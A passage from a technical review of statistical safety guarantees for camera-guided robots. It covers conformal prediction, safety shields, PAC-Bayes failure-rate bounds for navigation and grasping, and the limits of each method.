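Geng and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α over a random starting state and the perception errors that follow, the state lies in the computed set at every step. If those sets avoid all unsafe states and α is 0.05, at least 95 percent of runs are safe.

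This guarantee applies to runs as a whole, not to each starting state separately. As with the robot that hits every glass door, the failures may all come from the same few starting states. The verifier covers every starting state in the given set, but only when the perception errors stay within the bounds, and from some starting states they may do so less than 95 percent of the time.

The probability also averages over the calibration data. Dong, Wu and Fang (2026) use the method in *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* to enlarge the ellipses that a robot fits around obstacles, and note that the actual coverage may differ from the target when the calibration set is limited. The coverage varies between calibration sets according to a known distribution. With 99 errors, there is about a 2.5 percent chance that the 95th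 smallest covers less than 90 percent of new errors.

An engineer who wants a guarantee for the calibration set actually collected can use a higher-ranked error as the bound. The second-largest of 99 errors covers at least 95 percent of new ones unless the calibration set was misleading, and the chance of collecting such a set is less than 4 percent. This again separates the probability for new errors from the probability of collecting a misleading calibration set, as other statistical guarantees do.

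### Allowing only actions that suit every plausible state

The same calculation can restrict a robot while it runs. A shield is a filter that blocks actions it classifies as unsafe. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) built one for a simplified aircraft taxiing problem with 15 states, made up of five positions across the taxiway and three headings. They used a small wheeled robot in a simulator in place of the aircraft.

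Conformal prediction turns the perception network's output into a set of possible states that contains the true one with, say, 95 percent probability. For each state and action, a model checker calculates the lowest achievable risk of failure within five steps after that action. A shield then allows an action only if this risk is below a limit λ in every state in the set. For example, if the aircraft could be in the centre or near the left edge, "go left" must be acceptable in both positions. Sometimes no action is acceptable in every state, and the aircraft gets stuck.

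The paper proves a safety bound only for perfect perception. If the aircraft starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, its chance of failing within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the bound is 96 percent, which is very weak even when the network makes no mistakes.

Scarbro and colleagues state the guarantee they want for real perception but cannot yet prove it, because their calibration images came from a robot placed at random on the taxiway, whereas a shielded robot reaches some states more often than others. As future work, they propose collecting new data with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating. The 95 percent coverage also applies to one image at a time. If the sets missed the true state independently, 79 percent of 30-step runs would contain at least one miss.

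In the model-checking results, the shield generally made failures less likely than a shield that relied on a single estimate. At 95 percent coverage, it also increased the chance of completing the run. At 99 percent and above, the sets grew so large that the aircraft often got stuck and completed fewer runs than with the single-estimate shield. These calculations draw a new perception error at every step, so they leave out persistent errors, such as those caused by a stain on the taxiway.

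### Checking the error model in a new setting

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to measure whether an error model still applies after the surroundings change. They divide the states into tiles and count how often the network gives each possible estimate in each tile. They then compute a confidence interval for each estimate's probability, rather than a single value, and a model checker finds the lowest chance of success that any probabilities in those intervals allow.

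The result is a nested guarantee, in which a lower bound on the success rate holds unless the data were misleading. In a synthetic task where a robot moves to a target of uncertain position, the data had at most a 5 percent chance of being misleading, and otherwise the robot succeeds in at least 69 percent of runs from the far corner. The robot succeeded in every run in four sets of 1,000, so the bound is loose.

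The nested guarantee requires all the intervals to be correct at once. The published algorithm divides the 5 percent among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the tiles, so the true confidence may be lower.

For a new setting, the team collects fresh data and computes the probability, given those data, that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. In the synthetic task, the median probability across the tiles was between 0.65 and 0.78 when nothing had changed. The median was zero in all ten altered settings, where a constant offset in the estimates had reduced the success rate to between 3 and 51 percent. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller offsets from the comparison because they could not clearly classify them, but an engineer would most need the check in those cases.

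The median also cannot show that the old proof carries over, because their theorem requires the error rates in every tile to lie within their intervals. If each of the 576 tiles independently had a 0.7 chance of meeting this condition, the chance that all of them would meet it is about 10⁻⁸⁹. The median can still indicate a large change.

Their mountain car result is narrower than Geng and colleagues'. The reported 99.9 percent guarantee applies to starts high on the final slope with the car at or near its top speed, which leaves out the difficult part of the climb.

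### When the controller or the setting changes

Dean and colleagues observe that if engineers collect data with one controller and use them to design another, the new controller will receive different images. For example, suppose the perception network fails badly at one place in a corridor, and the old controller passes through it in 1 percent of runs. An error bound that has to hold in only 95 percent of runs can ignore those failures. If a new controller takes a slightly different path and crosses that place every time, the old bound may fail on every run, even though the camera, network and corridor are the same.

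This makes the method awkward to use in design. When a proof fails, a designer would naturally adjust the controller, but each adjustment requires new calibration runs. On a physical robot, engineers have to do those runs before they have proved the controller safe. Geng and colleagues avoided this danger by doing their calibration runs in simulation, so their bounds apply to the simulator's images.

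The slope condition of Dean and colleagues does not have this problem, because S describes the camera and the network in a given scene, whichever controller is used. Any controller that meets the condition stays within the region where the error bound holds. The drawback is that the condition relies on a worst-case assumption about S.

A change of setting affects both kinds of bound. In Geng and colleagues' mountain car experiment, the calibration and test runs used equally blurred images, which they describe as a distribution shift because the network had trained on sharp ones. The experiment shows that conformal prediction can measure a network's errors on images unlike its training data, but not that the bound still holds if conditions change after calibration, such as through heavier blur or different light. Peper and colleagues' check could reveal such a change, but it needs images from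 the new setting labelled with true states, and an engineer with enough of those could recalibrate instead.

For a robot that enters unfamiliar buildings, the 95 percent figure accounts for differences between buildings only if each calibration run comes from a separately drawn building.

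## Bounding the failure rate in environments the robot has not seen

In PAC-Bayes control, each separately sampled building counts as one data point, however many images the robot takes inside it. The method gives an upper bound on the failure rate in new buildings, and the bound holds even if engineers trained the policy in the sampled buildings.

### A whole run as one prediction

In supervised learning, a learned function receives an input, such as a photograph, predicts a label and incurs a loss if the label is wrong. If the training inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, existing theorems bound the average loss on new draws from it. Majumdar and colleagues applied these theorems to robots by replacing the photograph with the environment E, the predicted label with the complete run that the policy produces in E, and the loss with the cost C(π; E).

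The frames within a run depend heavily on one another, so they cannot serve as independent data points. With one cost per environment, only the environments have to be independent, but data become scarce.

If engineers fix a policy before sampling the test environments, they can bound its failure rate directly from the number of failures. This direct bound is not valid if they trained the policy in those same environments. Suppose 50 policies all have a true failure rate of 10 percent, and an engineer tries each one in the same 100 environments. If their results are independent, the luckiest policy will probably fail only about four times, so its observed failure rate will be less than half its true rate. PAC-Bayes theory corrects for this with a penalty that grows with how much the data influenced the choice of policy.

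### The theorem and its proof

Before seeing the environments, the engineer fixes a prior P₀, which is a probability distribution over policies. After seeing the results, the engineer chooses a posterior P, and the robot draws a policy at random from P before each run. Despite the names, P does not have to come from Bayes' rule. Let Ĉ(P) be the average cost in the N sampled environments and C(P) the average cost over the whole distribution D, both averaged over policies drawn from P as well. The KL divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

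KL(P‖P₀) = the average of ln(P(π)/P₀(π)) over policies π drawn from P.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the environments, every posterior P then satisfies

C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √[ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ].

Because the inequality holds for every P at once, the engineer may choose P after seeing the results, with the KL term as the penalty for that choice. The logarithm accounts for the risk of a misleading sample. It grows slowly as δ shrinks, so cutting δ from 1 percent to 0.01 percent adds only 4.6 to it.

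The proof compares two failure rates p and q by the quantity

kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero when they are equal and grows as they move apart. Take one policy with true failure rate c and sampled failure rate ĉ. Large gaps between the two are so rare that the average of exp(N·kl(ĉ‖c)) over all possible samples is at most 2√N, provided that N is at least 8. The same limit holds after averaging over policies drawn from the prior, because the engineer fixed the prior before drawing the sample. A quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. Unless the sample is misleading, the prior average of exp(N·kl(ĉ‖c)) is therefore at most 2√N/δ.

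A general inequality leads from the prior to the posterior. For any function h of the policy,

average of h under P ≤ KL(P‖P₀) + ln(average of exp(h) under P₀).

Setting h = N·kl(ĉ‖c) limits the average gap under the posterior. Since kl is convex, the gap between the average rates is no larger than the average gap, which gives

kl(Ĉ(P)‖C(P)) ≤ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / N.

The square-root formula follows from the inequality above because kl(p‖q) is at least 2(p − q)². This step loosens the bound when failures are rare, so Majumdar and colleagues compute their final bounds with the KL inverse, which is the largest C(P) that satisfies the inequality. Suppose the KL divergence is 3.9, δ is 0.01 and the policy fails in 5 percent of 1,000 environments. The square-root formula gives a bound of 13.0 percent, and the KL inverse gives 9.2 percent. With no failures, the bounds are 8.0 and 1.3 percent.

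### Training with the bound

The bound can also serve as the training objective. With a finite list of policies, a program simulates every policy in every sampled environment and records each policy's average cost. It then finds the probabilities to assign to the policies that minimise the square-root formula. Moving probability to the policies with the lowest costs reduces Ĉ(P) but raises the KL term, so the best posterior usually keeps some probability on several policies. For any fixed value of the square-root term, this is a convex problem that standard solvers handle in a fraction of a second. The program tries 100 values and keeps the best result.

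A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, so Majumdar and colleagues use a normal distribution for each weight. If weight i has mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ under the prior, and mean μᵢ and variance sᵢ under the posterior, then

KL(P‖P₀) = ½ × the sum over i of [ (μᵢ − mᵢ)²/vᵢ + sᵢ/vᵢ − 1 − ln(sᵢ/vᵢ) ].

Training adjusts the posterior means and variances by gradient descent, drawing one random network at each step. The collision cost is either 0 or 1, so it has no useful gradient, and training uses a smooth substitute, such as how close the robot came to an obstacle. The final bound uses the real collision cost. Averaging that cost over every possible network is impossible, so the bound uses the average over thousands of networks sampled from the finished posterior, plus a small allowance for sampling error. There is a small additional probability that this allowance is too small.

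Handling wind gusts and other random disturbances takes little extra work if they can be simulated. Training does not change their distribution, so they add nothing to the KL term.

### Fifty steering rules

Majumdar and colleagues tested the finite method on a simulated vehicle that drives at 2.5 metres per second for five seconds among 20 to 40 cylinders. Its depth sensor measures distances along 20 rays, which gives the controller far fewer numbers than a camera image would. The steering command is a weighted sum of the inverse distances, so close obstacles affect it most. Two parameters determine the weights, and a grid of values for these parameters gives 50 policies.

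The prior gave each policy a probability of 1/50, so the KL term is at most ln 50, or about 3.9. It reaches this maximum when the posterior puts all its probability on one policy. The table gives the bounds for δ = 0.01, along with true failure rates estimated from 100,000 further environments.

| Sampled environments | Bound on failure rate | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.178 | 0.087 |
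| 500 | 0.135 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.083 |

With 100 environments, the bound is about twice the true failure rate of 8.7 percent. The formula implies that the posterior failed in fewer than 5 percent of those 100 environments, so the sample understated the true rate and the penalty was needed. Most of that penalty came from the logarithm, which is 7.6 at this sample size, rather than from the choice among 50 policies. The extra environments mainly tightened the bound. They barely improved the driving, because 100 were already enough to find a good rule.

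Majumdar and colleagues trained a more flexible policy by letting ten of the steering weights vary freely and training a normal distribution over them with 100 environments. The true failure rate fell to 7.5 percent, but the bound rose to 22.4 percent, so choosing between the two methods by their bounds alone would have favored the one that crashes more often.

They also tested the finite method on a real drone, a 75-gram Parrot Swing flying at 2 metres per second through a netted area with large cylinders. With 100 steering rules and 1,000 simulated environments, the guaranteed success rate was 88.6 percent at 99 percent confidence. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. This result agrees with the guarantee but is weak evidence for it, because it is compatible with any true success rate from about 68 to 99 percent.

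The drone had no sensor to detect obstacles. A motion-capture system tracked the drone and the cylinders, and a computer calculated what a 40-ray depth sensor would have measured. The flights therefore tested the model of the drone's motion, but not the effect of noise and missing pixels in real depth images.

### Why large networks loosen the bound

The number of weights in a network does not appear in the theorem. Even a network with a billion weights has a KL term of zero if training leaves the posterior equal to the prior. But the KL term is a sum over weights, so small changes in many weights can add up to a large KL term.

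Suppose training moves each of a million weights by a tenth of its prior standard deviation and leaves the variances unchanged. The KL term is then ½ × 1,000,000 × 0.01, or 5,000. Even if the robot never fails in 1,000 sampled environments, the bound on its failure rate is 99.3 percent. Lowering the bound to 10 percent would take about 48,000 environments without a failure.

A prior that is already close to a good policy reduces this penalty because the posterior does not have to move far from it. Engineers may base the prior on physics, human demonstrations or training in other environments, but it must not depend on the environments whose results enter the bound. Any prior that meets this condition gives a valid bound, though a bad one makes it loose.

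### Choosing among trained networks

*Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives* (Veer and Majumdar, 2020) kept the penalty of the 50 steering rules while using neural networks. Its simulated drone chooses from 25 motion primitives, short flight paths computed in advance. A network with 13,943 weights receives a 50-by-50-pixel depth image and helps score each path. The drone flies the highest-scoring path, then chooses again.

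They first used 480 environments to train a normal distribution over the network's weights. The training method was evolution strategies, which tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that lower the cost. They then drew 50 networks from this distribution, gave each a prior probability of 1/50, and used a fresh set of environments to choose the posterior over them. The KL term could again be at most 3.9, because it compared distributions over 50 fixed networks rather than over 13,943 weights.

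The same approach trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross sloping ground using a depth image and its joint sensors. Its network had 944 weights, and its prior came from only ten environments. All the bounds below hold with 99 percent confidence.

| Robot | Environments for the bound | Bound on average cost | Estimated true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 1,000 | 26.0% | 18.3% |
| Drone | 2,000 | 23.0% | 18.4% |
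| Drone | 4,000 | 21.6% | 18.4% |
| Four-legged robot | 1,000 | 23.9% | 18.3% |
| Four-legged robot | 2,000 | 21.9% | 18.3% |
| Four-legged robot | 4,000 | 20.7% | 17.8% |

Most of these figures come from another formula that follows from the same theorem. If R is the expression under the square root in the original formula, it is

C(P) ≤ ( √(Ĉ(P) + R) + √R )².

Veer and Majumdar prove that this is the tighter of the two formulas whenever its value is below a quarter.

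The drone's cost in the table is the share of the 12-second flight remaining when it hits something, and the walking robot's is the share of a six-metre course it does not cover, so neither is a collision rate. A drone that crashed four-fifths of the way through every flight would have a cost of 20 percent and satisfy the drone's last bound, although Veer and Majumdar describe that result as getting through 78.45 percent of unseen courses on average. A guarantee about collisions would need a cost of 1 for every crash.

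The drone's true cost stays at about 18 percent no matter how many environments the method uses. The posterior can only put more weight on the best of the 50 networks, so reducing the cost further requires a better prior.

### Ten numbers that steer a network

Ren and colleagues reduced the KL term in another way, which leaves more room for training. Their simulated Fetch robot, a wheeled base with a camera, had to get past furniture to reach a target using colour and depth images of 200 by 200 pixels. At each step it could move 20 centimetres forwards or backwards, or turn left or right by 0.2 radians.

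Someone steered the robot by keyboard through 100 environments, twice in each, which took about 90 minutes. A conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together, then learned from these demonstrations. One network compresses three steps of a demonstration into ten numbers, called z. The other predicts the demonstrator's action from an image and z. Training also pushes the values of z towards a standard normal distribution, so that a z drawn from it at random tends to produce sensible behaviour.

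Ren and colleagues then froze the second network. Each value of z gives a different policy, so one value might lead the robot around the left side of a table and another around the right. The prior is the standard normal distribution over z. Further training in new environments changes only the means and spreads of the ten numbers in z, whatever the size of the frozen network. Moving all ten means by one standard deviation would add only 5 to the KL term. The posterior they report for 1,000 environments has a KL term of about 7.7.

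Policies drawn from the prior succeeded in 65.4 percent of test environments. After training in 500 new environments, the robot had a guaranteed success rate of 72.3 percent and succeeded in 79.1 percent of 2,000 test environments. With 1,000 training environments, the guaranteed rate was 74.1 percent and the test success rate was 79.9 percent. Both guarantees hold with 99 percent confidence.

The prior's variety mattered as much as its average quality. Ren and colleagues compared the varied prior with a narrower one that performed about as well before the second stage but always took the same gap on the left. After training with the bound, the varied prior reached 79.9 percent and the narrow one 70.6 percent. When furniture blocked the usual gap, the narrow prior offered few alternatives that training could favour.

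The guarantee covers new furniture in one known room layout, not new homes. Every run used the same simulated house, start and target. Only a table and a chair changed, drawn from 293 tables and 266 chairs and placed at random between the start and target. The simulator moved the robot directly to each new position instead of modelling its wheels, and Ren and colleagues did not repeat the navigation test on a physical robot.

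### When a test set does better

If a good prior helps, an engineer could take the idea to its limit by training the policy completely in some environments, freezing it and using the others only for testing. The KL term is then zero. For a frozen policy, an older inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

kl(ĉ‖c) ≤ ln(1/δ)/N.

If the robot fails in 5 percent of 1,000 test environments and δ = 0.01, this bounds the failure rate at 7.4 percent. The bound in the earlier example, with a KL term of 3.9, was 9.2 percent. Ren and colleagues' 2,000 test environments alone would guarantee a success rate of about 77 percent, higher than the PAC-Bayes guarantee of 74.1 percent.

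The advantage of PAC-Bayes is that the same environments can improve the policy and support the bound. Ren and colleagues raised the success rate by more than 14 percentage points and obtained a guarantee without setting aside any of the 1,000 environments. When new environments are easy to generate, as in a simulator, a large separate test set is simpler and usually gives a tighter bound. When each environment is a real building that somebody has to visit or scan, the choice is less clear, because buildings kept for testing can't be used for training.

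### Bounds for reinforcement learning

Recent PAC-Bayes work on reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards by trial and error, mostly addresses the narrower problem of how accurately a policy's performance can be predicted. In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) took frozen policies for five simulated walking and running robots, ran each policy 100 times, and trained networks to predict the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Their bound limits the error of those predictions, so an engineer can use it to judge how far to trust a forecast of the robot's performance. It does not limit the failure rate, because the forecast can be accurate even if the robot reliably falls over.

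Their main contribution is a way to build better priors from little data by splitting the runs into parts and using the earlier parts to form a prior for the later ones. At each stage they bound only the difference between the new predictor's error and a fraction of the old one's, then add back that fraction of the previous bound. The difference usually varies less than the error, so it is easier to bound. With six stages, the bounds for one of the robots were about as tight as those from simpler methods with twice as much data.

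Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, bound the expected reward of the policy itself. Their theorem works with the individual steps of a run, which are not independent, and corrects for this with the mixing time τ, roughly the number of steps after which the robot's starting state no longer matters. For T long runs, rewards of at most r per step and a discount factor γ, the expected total reward is below its estimate by no more than

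√[ r² τ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(√2/δ)) / (T(1 − γ²)) ].

Majumdar and colleagues count each run as one data point, which avoids the mixing time τ but has to allow for the full range of possible total rewards. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the new formula is tighter only when τ is below (1 + γ)/(2(1 − γ)), or about 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

Zitouni and colleagues used their bound to guide training on four simulated locomotion tasks. The resulting policies performed about as well as those from the standard algorithm, and the guaranteed reward rose as training progressed. But the true mixing time of these robots is unknown, so the team estimates it from how quickly successive rewards become unrelated. An estimate that is too low makes the guarantee too strong, so they take the largest of several estimates.

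Both papers study new runs in the same environment, so neither bound covers a new building. This is the larger limitation for a robot that enters new buildings.

### Large vision-language-action policies

Many current robots use vision-language-action models, large networks that turn an image and a written instruction into an action. Several 2026 papers give bounds for large robot policies, but these bounds apply to different quantities than the PAC-Bayes bounds above.

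*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) comes closest to a failure-rate bound. Its robot estimates its error before each action and hands control to an expert when the estimate is above a threshold. By the theorem, the risk of failure is at most the expert's risk plus the probability that the robot's run departs from the expert's. That probability depends on how accurately the robot predicts its errors over the whole population of cases, and a sample can only provide an estimate of that accuracy. The theorem shows why better error estimates reduce failures, but it does not by itself turn a count of test failures into a guarantee.

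*AURA* (2026) computes a numerical bound for a robot policy with limited memory. The theorem behind the bound requires the largest possible errors, but the paper uses average errors measured in the states the robot visited. It calls the bound loose and does not claim a formal guarantee. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) proves a limit on how capable a model can be while also resisting altered images. For current models, this limit is loose by about 1,000 nats (units of information), so it cannot predict performance. The paper also cites tests in which image changes too small for people to notice cut one model's success rate from 95 percent to under 5 percent. A statistical bound from ordinary images would not cover such deliberate changes.

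Measurements also show that success on familiar tasks cannot replace a bound on failures in unfamiliar environments. *Colosseum V2* (2026) compared a smaller policy, ACT, with the larger π0.5. ACT succeeded in 29.2 percent of unaltered one-arm tasks and 44.5 percent of unaltered two-arm tasks, compared with 21.2 and 12.6 percent for π0.5, but π0.5 handled changes such as different colours and lighting better.

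*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) instead adds a verified shield to a large indoor-navigation policy. In 18 runs with a physical robot, the shielded policy reached its goal 61.1 percent of the time and never collided. Without the shield, the policy succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8 percent of runs. The safety argument depends on the shield and its separate sensors, not on the large network. The 18 collision-free runs alone are consistent with a collision rate of up to 15 percent at 95 percent confidence, and all of them took place in one indoor setting.

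The formula for bounding a frozen policy's failure rate does not involve the number of weights, so a billion-weight model needs no more test environments than a small one. The environments must be drawn independently and must not have been used in training. The second condition is hard to check when a model has learned from a huge collection of images and robot recordings.

### What an average means for one building

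A bound on the average failure rate gives no guarantee for any one building, as the example of the robot that hits every glass door showed. The bound is therefore less useful to a building owner than to a manufacturer or insurer with robots in many buildings, who is concerned with the total number of failures.

The average limits how many buildings can have a high failure rate. If the failure rate averages at most 12 percent across buildings, then at most 24 percent of buildings can have a failure rate of 50 percent or more. An owner can treat a building as a random draw and use that figure only if they know nothing else about it that could affect the failure rate, such as that it has glass doors.

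Engineers could compute a separate bound for buildings with glass doors, but they would have fewer samples. If 5 percent of 1,000 sampled buildings have glass doors, only 50 remain. Even if the robot never failed in those 50, the bound would be 20 percent with a KL term of 3.9 and δ = 0.01. Computing separate bounds for many building types also requires dividing δ among the bounds.

The 12 percent bound also applies only to the average failure rate over policies drawn at random from the posterior. Up to a quarter of those policies could have a failure rate of 48 percent or more, and a manufacturer might draw one of them and install it in every robot. Majumdar and colleagues list guarantees for a single fixed policy as future work. In the meantime, the manufacturer can freeze the chosen network and test it in fresh environments.

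An owner can also bound the failure rate in a particular building, but only after testing the robot there. If a frozen policy completes 100 independent runs without a collision, its collision rate in that building is at most 4.5 percent with 99 percent confidence, provided later runs have the same mix of starting points, furniture and lighting.

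## Guarantees for grasping unseen objects

A robot arm that clears tables may handle a given object only once, whereas a navigation robot can be tested repeatedly in one building. A guarantee for the arm therefore has to cover objects that nobody has tested. Contact between the fingers and the object makes grasping difficult to verify, although in one respect it looks easier than navigation, because an arm that plans from a single image does not accumulate errors over hundreds of frames.

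### What the camera cannot see

Whether a grasp holds depends on friction and weight, and a depth image shows neither. If two fingers each squeeze with force F, and the coefficient of friction is μ, they can hold up an object of weight W only if

2μF ≥ W.

*Variational Neural Belief Parameterizations for Robust Dexterous Grasping under Multimodal Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Kalyanaraman et al., 2026) lists friction coefficients of 0.20 to 0.35 for metal cans and 0.50 to 0.80 for the felt of a tennis ball. With a squeeze of 5 newtons per finger, the gripper could hold a can of at most 200 to 360 grams, depending on the can's surface, so a full can of soup might stay in the gripper or slip out. A robot can infer friction only after making contact, from touch sensors and joint readings.

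The camera also sees only one side of the object. The hidden side of a mug may have a handle in the path of a finger, or no back wall at all. For almost any image, some possible object would produce the same image but cause the chosen grasp to fail. A worst-case proof therefore has to assume something about the hidden side, for example that the object is one of a list of known shapes.

### How a millimetre changes the outcome

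Suppose a gripper with two fingers 80 millimetres apart comes down over a block 70 millimetres wide. If the block were centred, it would have 5 millimetres of clearance on each side, but the camera's estimate of its position is slightly wrong, so it is slightly off-centre. The fingers then close and the arm lifts by 100 millimetres. If the block slides without turning or tipping, four sequences of events are possible.

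| Block's centre, relative to the gripper | First contact | After the lift |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 mm to the left | Left finger lands on top | Block still on the table |
| 0 to 5 mm to the left | Left finger touches the side | Block in the gripper, centred |
| 0 to 5 mm to the right | Right finger touches the side | Block in the gripper, centred |
| More than 5 mm to the right | Right finger lands on top | Block still on the table |

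If the error can be up to 6 millimetres either way, the starting positions form one unbroken range. After the lift, however, the block is either 100 millimetres up or still on the table, so the reachable set has split into separate pieces. A verifier that stores a single range of heights has to include everything from 0 to 100 millimetres, and therefore cannot show that the arm lifted the block.

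Linear bounds do not solve this, because the height jumps by 100 millimetres where the error passes 5 millimetres. The upper and lower lines must be at least 100 millimetres apart there, however narrow the range of errors. Splitting the range exactly at the jump works in this example, but for a real object the place to split depends on its shape, angle and friction, and the number of cases grows quickly. A hand with five fingertips, each touching the object or not, has 32 combinations of contacts at every step.

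Small over-approximations also matter more in grasping than in corridor navigation. If the true error never exceeds 4.8 millimetres, every grasp succeeds, but a computed range that is 0.3 millimetres too wide includes errors that would land a finger on top of the block and make the grasp fail. In a corridor, the same excess would only bring the computed set 0.3 millimetres closer to the wall.

Statistical methods can represent split outcomes more easily. *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (Marques, Popov and Berenson, 2026) runs an approximate motion model many times to generate possible outcomes, called particles. It then measures how far the true outcome was from the nearest particle on calibration data, and uses conformal prediction to turn those distances into a radius. The predicted region consists of every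 physically possible position within that radius of at least one particle, so it can have several separate pieces. The method also adjusts the radius to the kind of contact.

In simulations of a marble labyrinth and of a peg entering a tight hole, this raised the success rate by up to 30 percentage points over the best alternative. The guarantee covers only one step ahead, and it assumes that the robot's current state and the shape of the obstacles are known exactly. When an arm grasps an unfamiliar object, neither the object's full shape nor its exact position is known.

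### Trapping the object before gripping it

Contact can also remove uncertainty. In the two middle rows of the table, the closing fingers pushed the block to the centre regardless of where it started. In *Certified Grasping*, Aceituno-Cabezas, Ballester and Rodriguez (2019) plan finger motions that use this effect and prove three properties of those motions.

- Invariance: at the start, the fingers surround the object so that it cannot leave without passing through one of them. Roboticists call this a cage.
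- Convergence: the fingers then move so that the cage never opens and the range of angles the object can take keeps shrinking, until only one position and angle remain.
- Observability: at the end, the robot can work out the object's position and angle from the positions of its fingers alone.

A block between two flat, parallel fingers fails the observability test because it can slide along them without moving either finger. In the plane, the test requires four contacts. The lines perpendicular to the object's surface at these contacts must not all meet at one point, or the object could still turn slightly about that point.

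To plan a motion, the method considers the object at a series of fixed angles. At each angle, every finger blocks a region of positions, since the object cannot overlap the finger. The object is caged if these regions join into a closed loop around its position and the loops at neighbouring angles connect. A mixed-integer program, with binary variables that indicate which regions overlap, then searches for the smoothest finger path that keeps the cage closed until the object cannot move.

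Aceituno-Cabezas and colleagues tested the method in simulation on 12 random polygons with four to six sides, using four disc-shaped fingers. The program found a path for each polygon in 25 to 45 seconds. Each path brought its polygon to the same final pose from many random starting poses, with angles varying by up to 15 degrees either way. In another simulation, a T-shaped object started from 100 different poses. The certified motion always brought it to the planned pose, whereas a standard method, which looks only for final contacts that can resist any push, often left it in a different pose. A two-armed robot then grasped four flat objects ten times each, without feedback during the motion. The starting angles varied by up to 22.5 degrees either way, and every run ended in the planned pose.

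The proof assumes that objects are flat polygons whose exact shape the planner knows, and that fingers are points. It leaves out friction, so it does not rule out an object jamming between two fingers before reaching its final pose. No object jammed in the 40 physical runs, which had real friction, but that is too few runs to show that jamming is rare. In the simulated tests, the planner fixed the range of angles but gave no firm guarantee on how far the object could be out of position.

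These certificates apply to a planned motion, not a learned policy, because no image affects what the fingers do. The camera in the physical tests only helped place the object within the permitted starting set. A learned policy chooses a different motion for each image, so each motion would need a certificate. A guarantee would also require proof that the real object's shape and pose lie in the set the certificate covers. For a known object, keypoint verification might supply the bound on the pose, and a motion that tolerates 15 degrees of error would not need a very accurate estimate. Planning the motion requires the object's shape, which is not available for an unknown object.

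### A guarantee from 2,000 objects

A statistical bound avoids the problem of contact because it depends only on whether each grasp succeeded. Majumdar and colleagues applied their PAC-Bayes method to a simulated KUKA arm with a depth camera above a table. They drew 2,000 objects at random from ShapeNet, a collection of more than 50,000 computer models, and shrank them to a size the gripper could hold. Each object got a random mass between 50 and 150 grams, and the simulator dropped it onto the table roughly upright and let it settle.

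The policy takes as input a depth image and a mask that marks the object's pixels. The centre of the mask gives a first guess at where to grasp. A large image-recognition network, pretrained on ordinary photographs, extracts features from the depth image, and three further layers turn them into a sideways correction to that guess and a wrist angle. The arm then moves to the corrected position, closes the gripper and lifts, without taking another image. A grasp counts as a success if the object rises more than 2 centimetres above the table.

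Only the three added layers have a prior and a posterior. The prior keeps their weights close to zero, which favours grasps near the object's centre. Training again used a smooth substitute for the cost. For each training object, the simulator tried 750 grasps (25 positions at 30 angles each) and picked the successful one that tolerated the largest error in angle. Training then moved the network's output towards that grasp. Angle took priority because it had a large effect on success in this simulation, while position mattered less.

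With 99 percent confidence, the resulting policy succeeds on at least 70.6 percent of new objects from the same source. It succeeded on 82.0 percent of 1,000 test objects. An identical network trained without the PAC-Bayes penalty succeeded on about 78.0 percent and had no guarantee. If both networks were tested on 1,000 objects, the four-point difference is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real, but it is weak evidence that the penalty improves grasping in general.

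Part of the gap between 70.6 and 82.0 percent comes from an allowance of about 5 percentage points for averaging over only 1,000 sampled networks, which doesn't depend on the number of objects. Majumdar and colleagues expect that sampling more networks would improve the bound. The KL term seems to have been small for such a large network. If the policy failed on 17 or 18 percent of the training objects, the published bound implies a KL term of about 10 to 20.

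The guarantee applies to ShapeNet objects in this simulator, with these masses and this way of dropping them. The team did not repeat the grasping test on a physical arm, and the result would carry over to one only if the simulator got the contact forces right. The statistical method therefore still needs an accurate model, but the model is in the simulator rather than the proof, so an engineer can make it detailed without having to analyse it.

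### Mugs and boxes on a physical arm

Ren and colleagues tested two of their bounds in physical trials. Both tasks used a Franka Panda arm with an overhead depth camera, and the policies learned entirely in simulation. As in their navigation experiment, a person first demonstrated the task, and training with the bound then adjusted a few numbers that control the behavior of a frozen network.

The mug demonstrations were 300 grasps along the rim, which took about an hour to record. The policy chooses a grasp position and angle from one image. A grasp succeeds if the mug rises 10 centimetres and the gripper's palm does not touch it. Policies drawn from the prior succeeded 83.3 percent of the time. Some grasped the rim at points that did not work, and further training concentrated the grasps around one reliable place.

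In the pushing task, the arm slides a box across a tabletop to a target area. Control is fully closed-loop, with a new image taken five times a second and contact throughout. The boxes varied in size and weighed 100 to 200 grams. The harder version allowed a wider range of starting positions. The guarantees in the table hold with 99 percent confidence, and the last column gives the results of three sets of physical trials.

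| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed rate | Rate in simulated tests | Successes on the physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs | 500 | 93.0% | 98.4% | 25, 25 and 24 of 25 |
| Pushing, easy | 1,000 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 12, 13 and 14 of 15 |
| Pushing, hard | 1,000 | 79.1% | 86.4% | 12, 12 and 12 of 15 |

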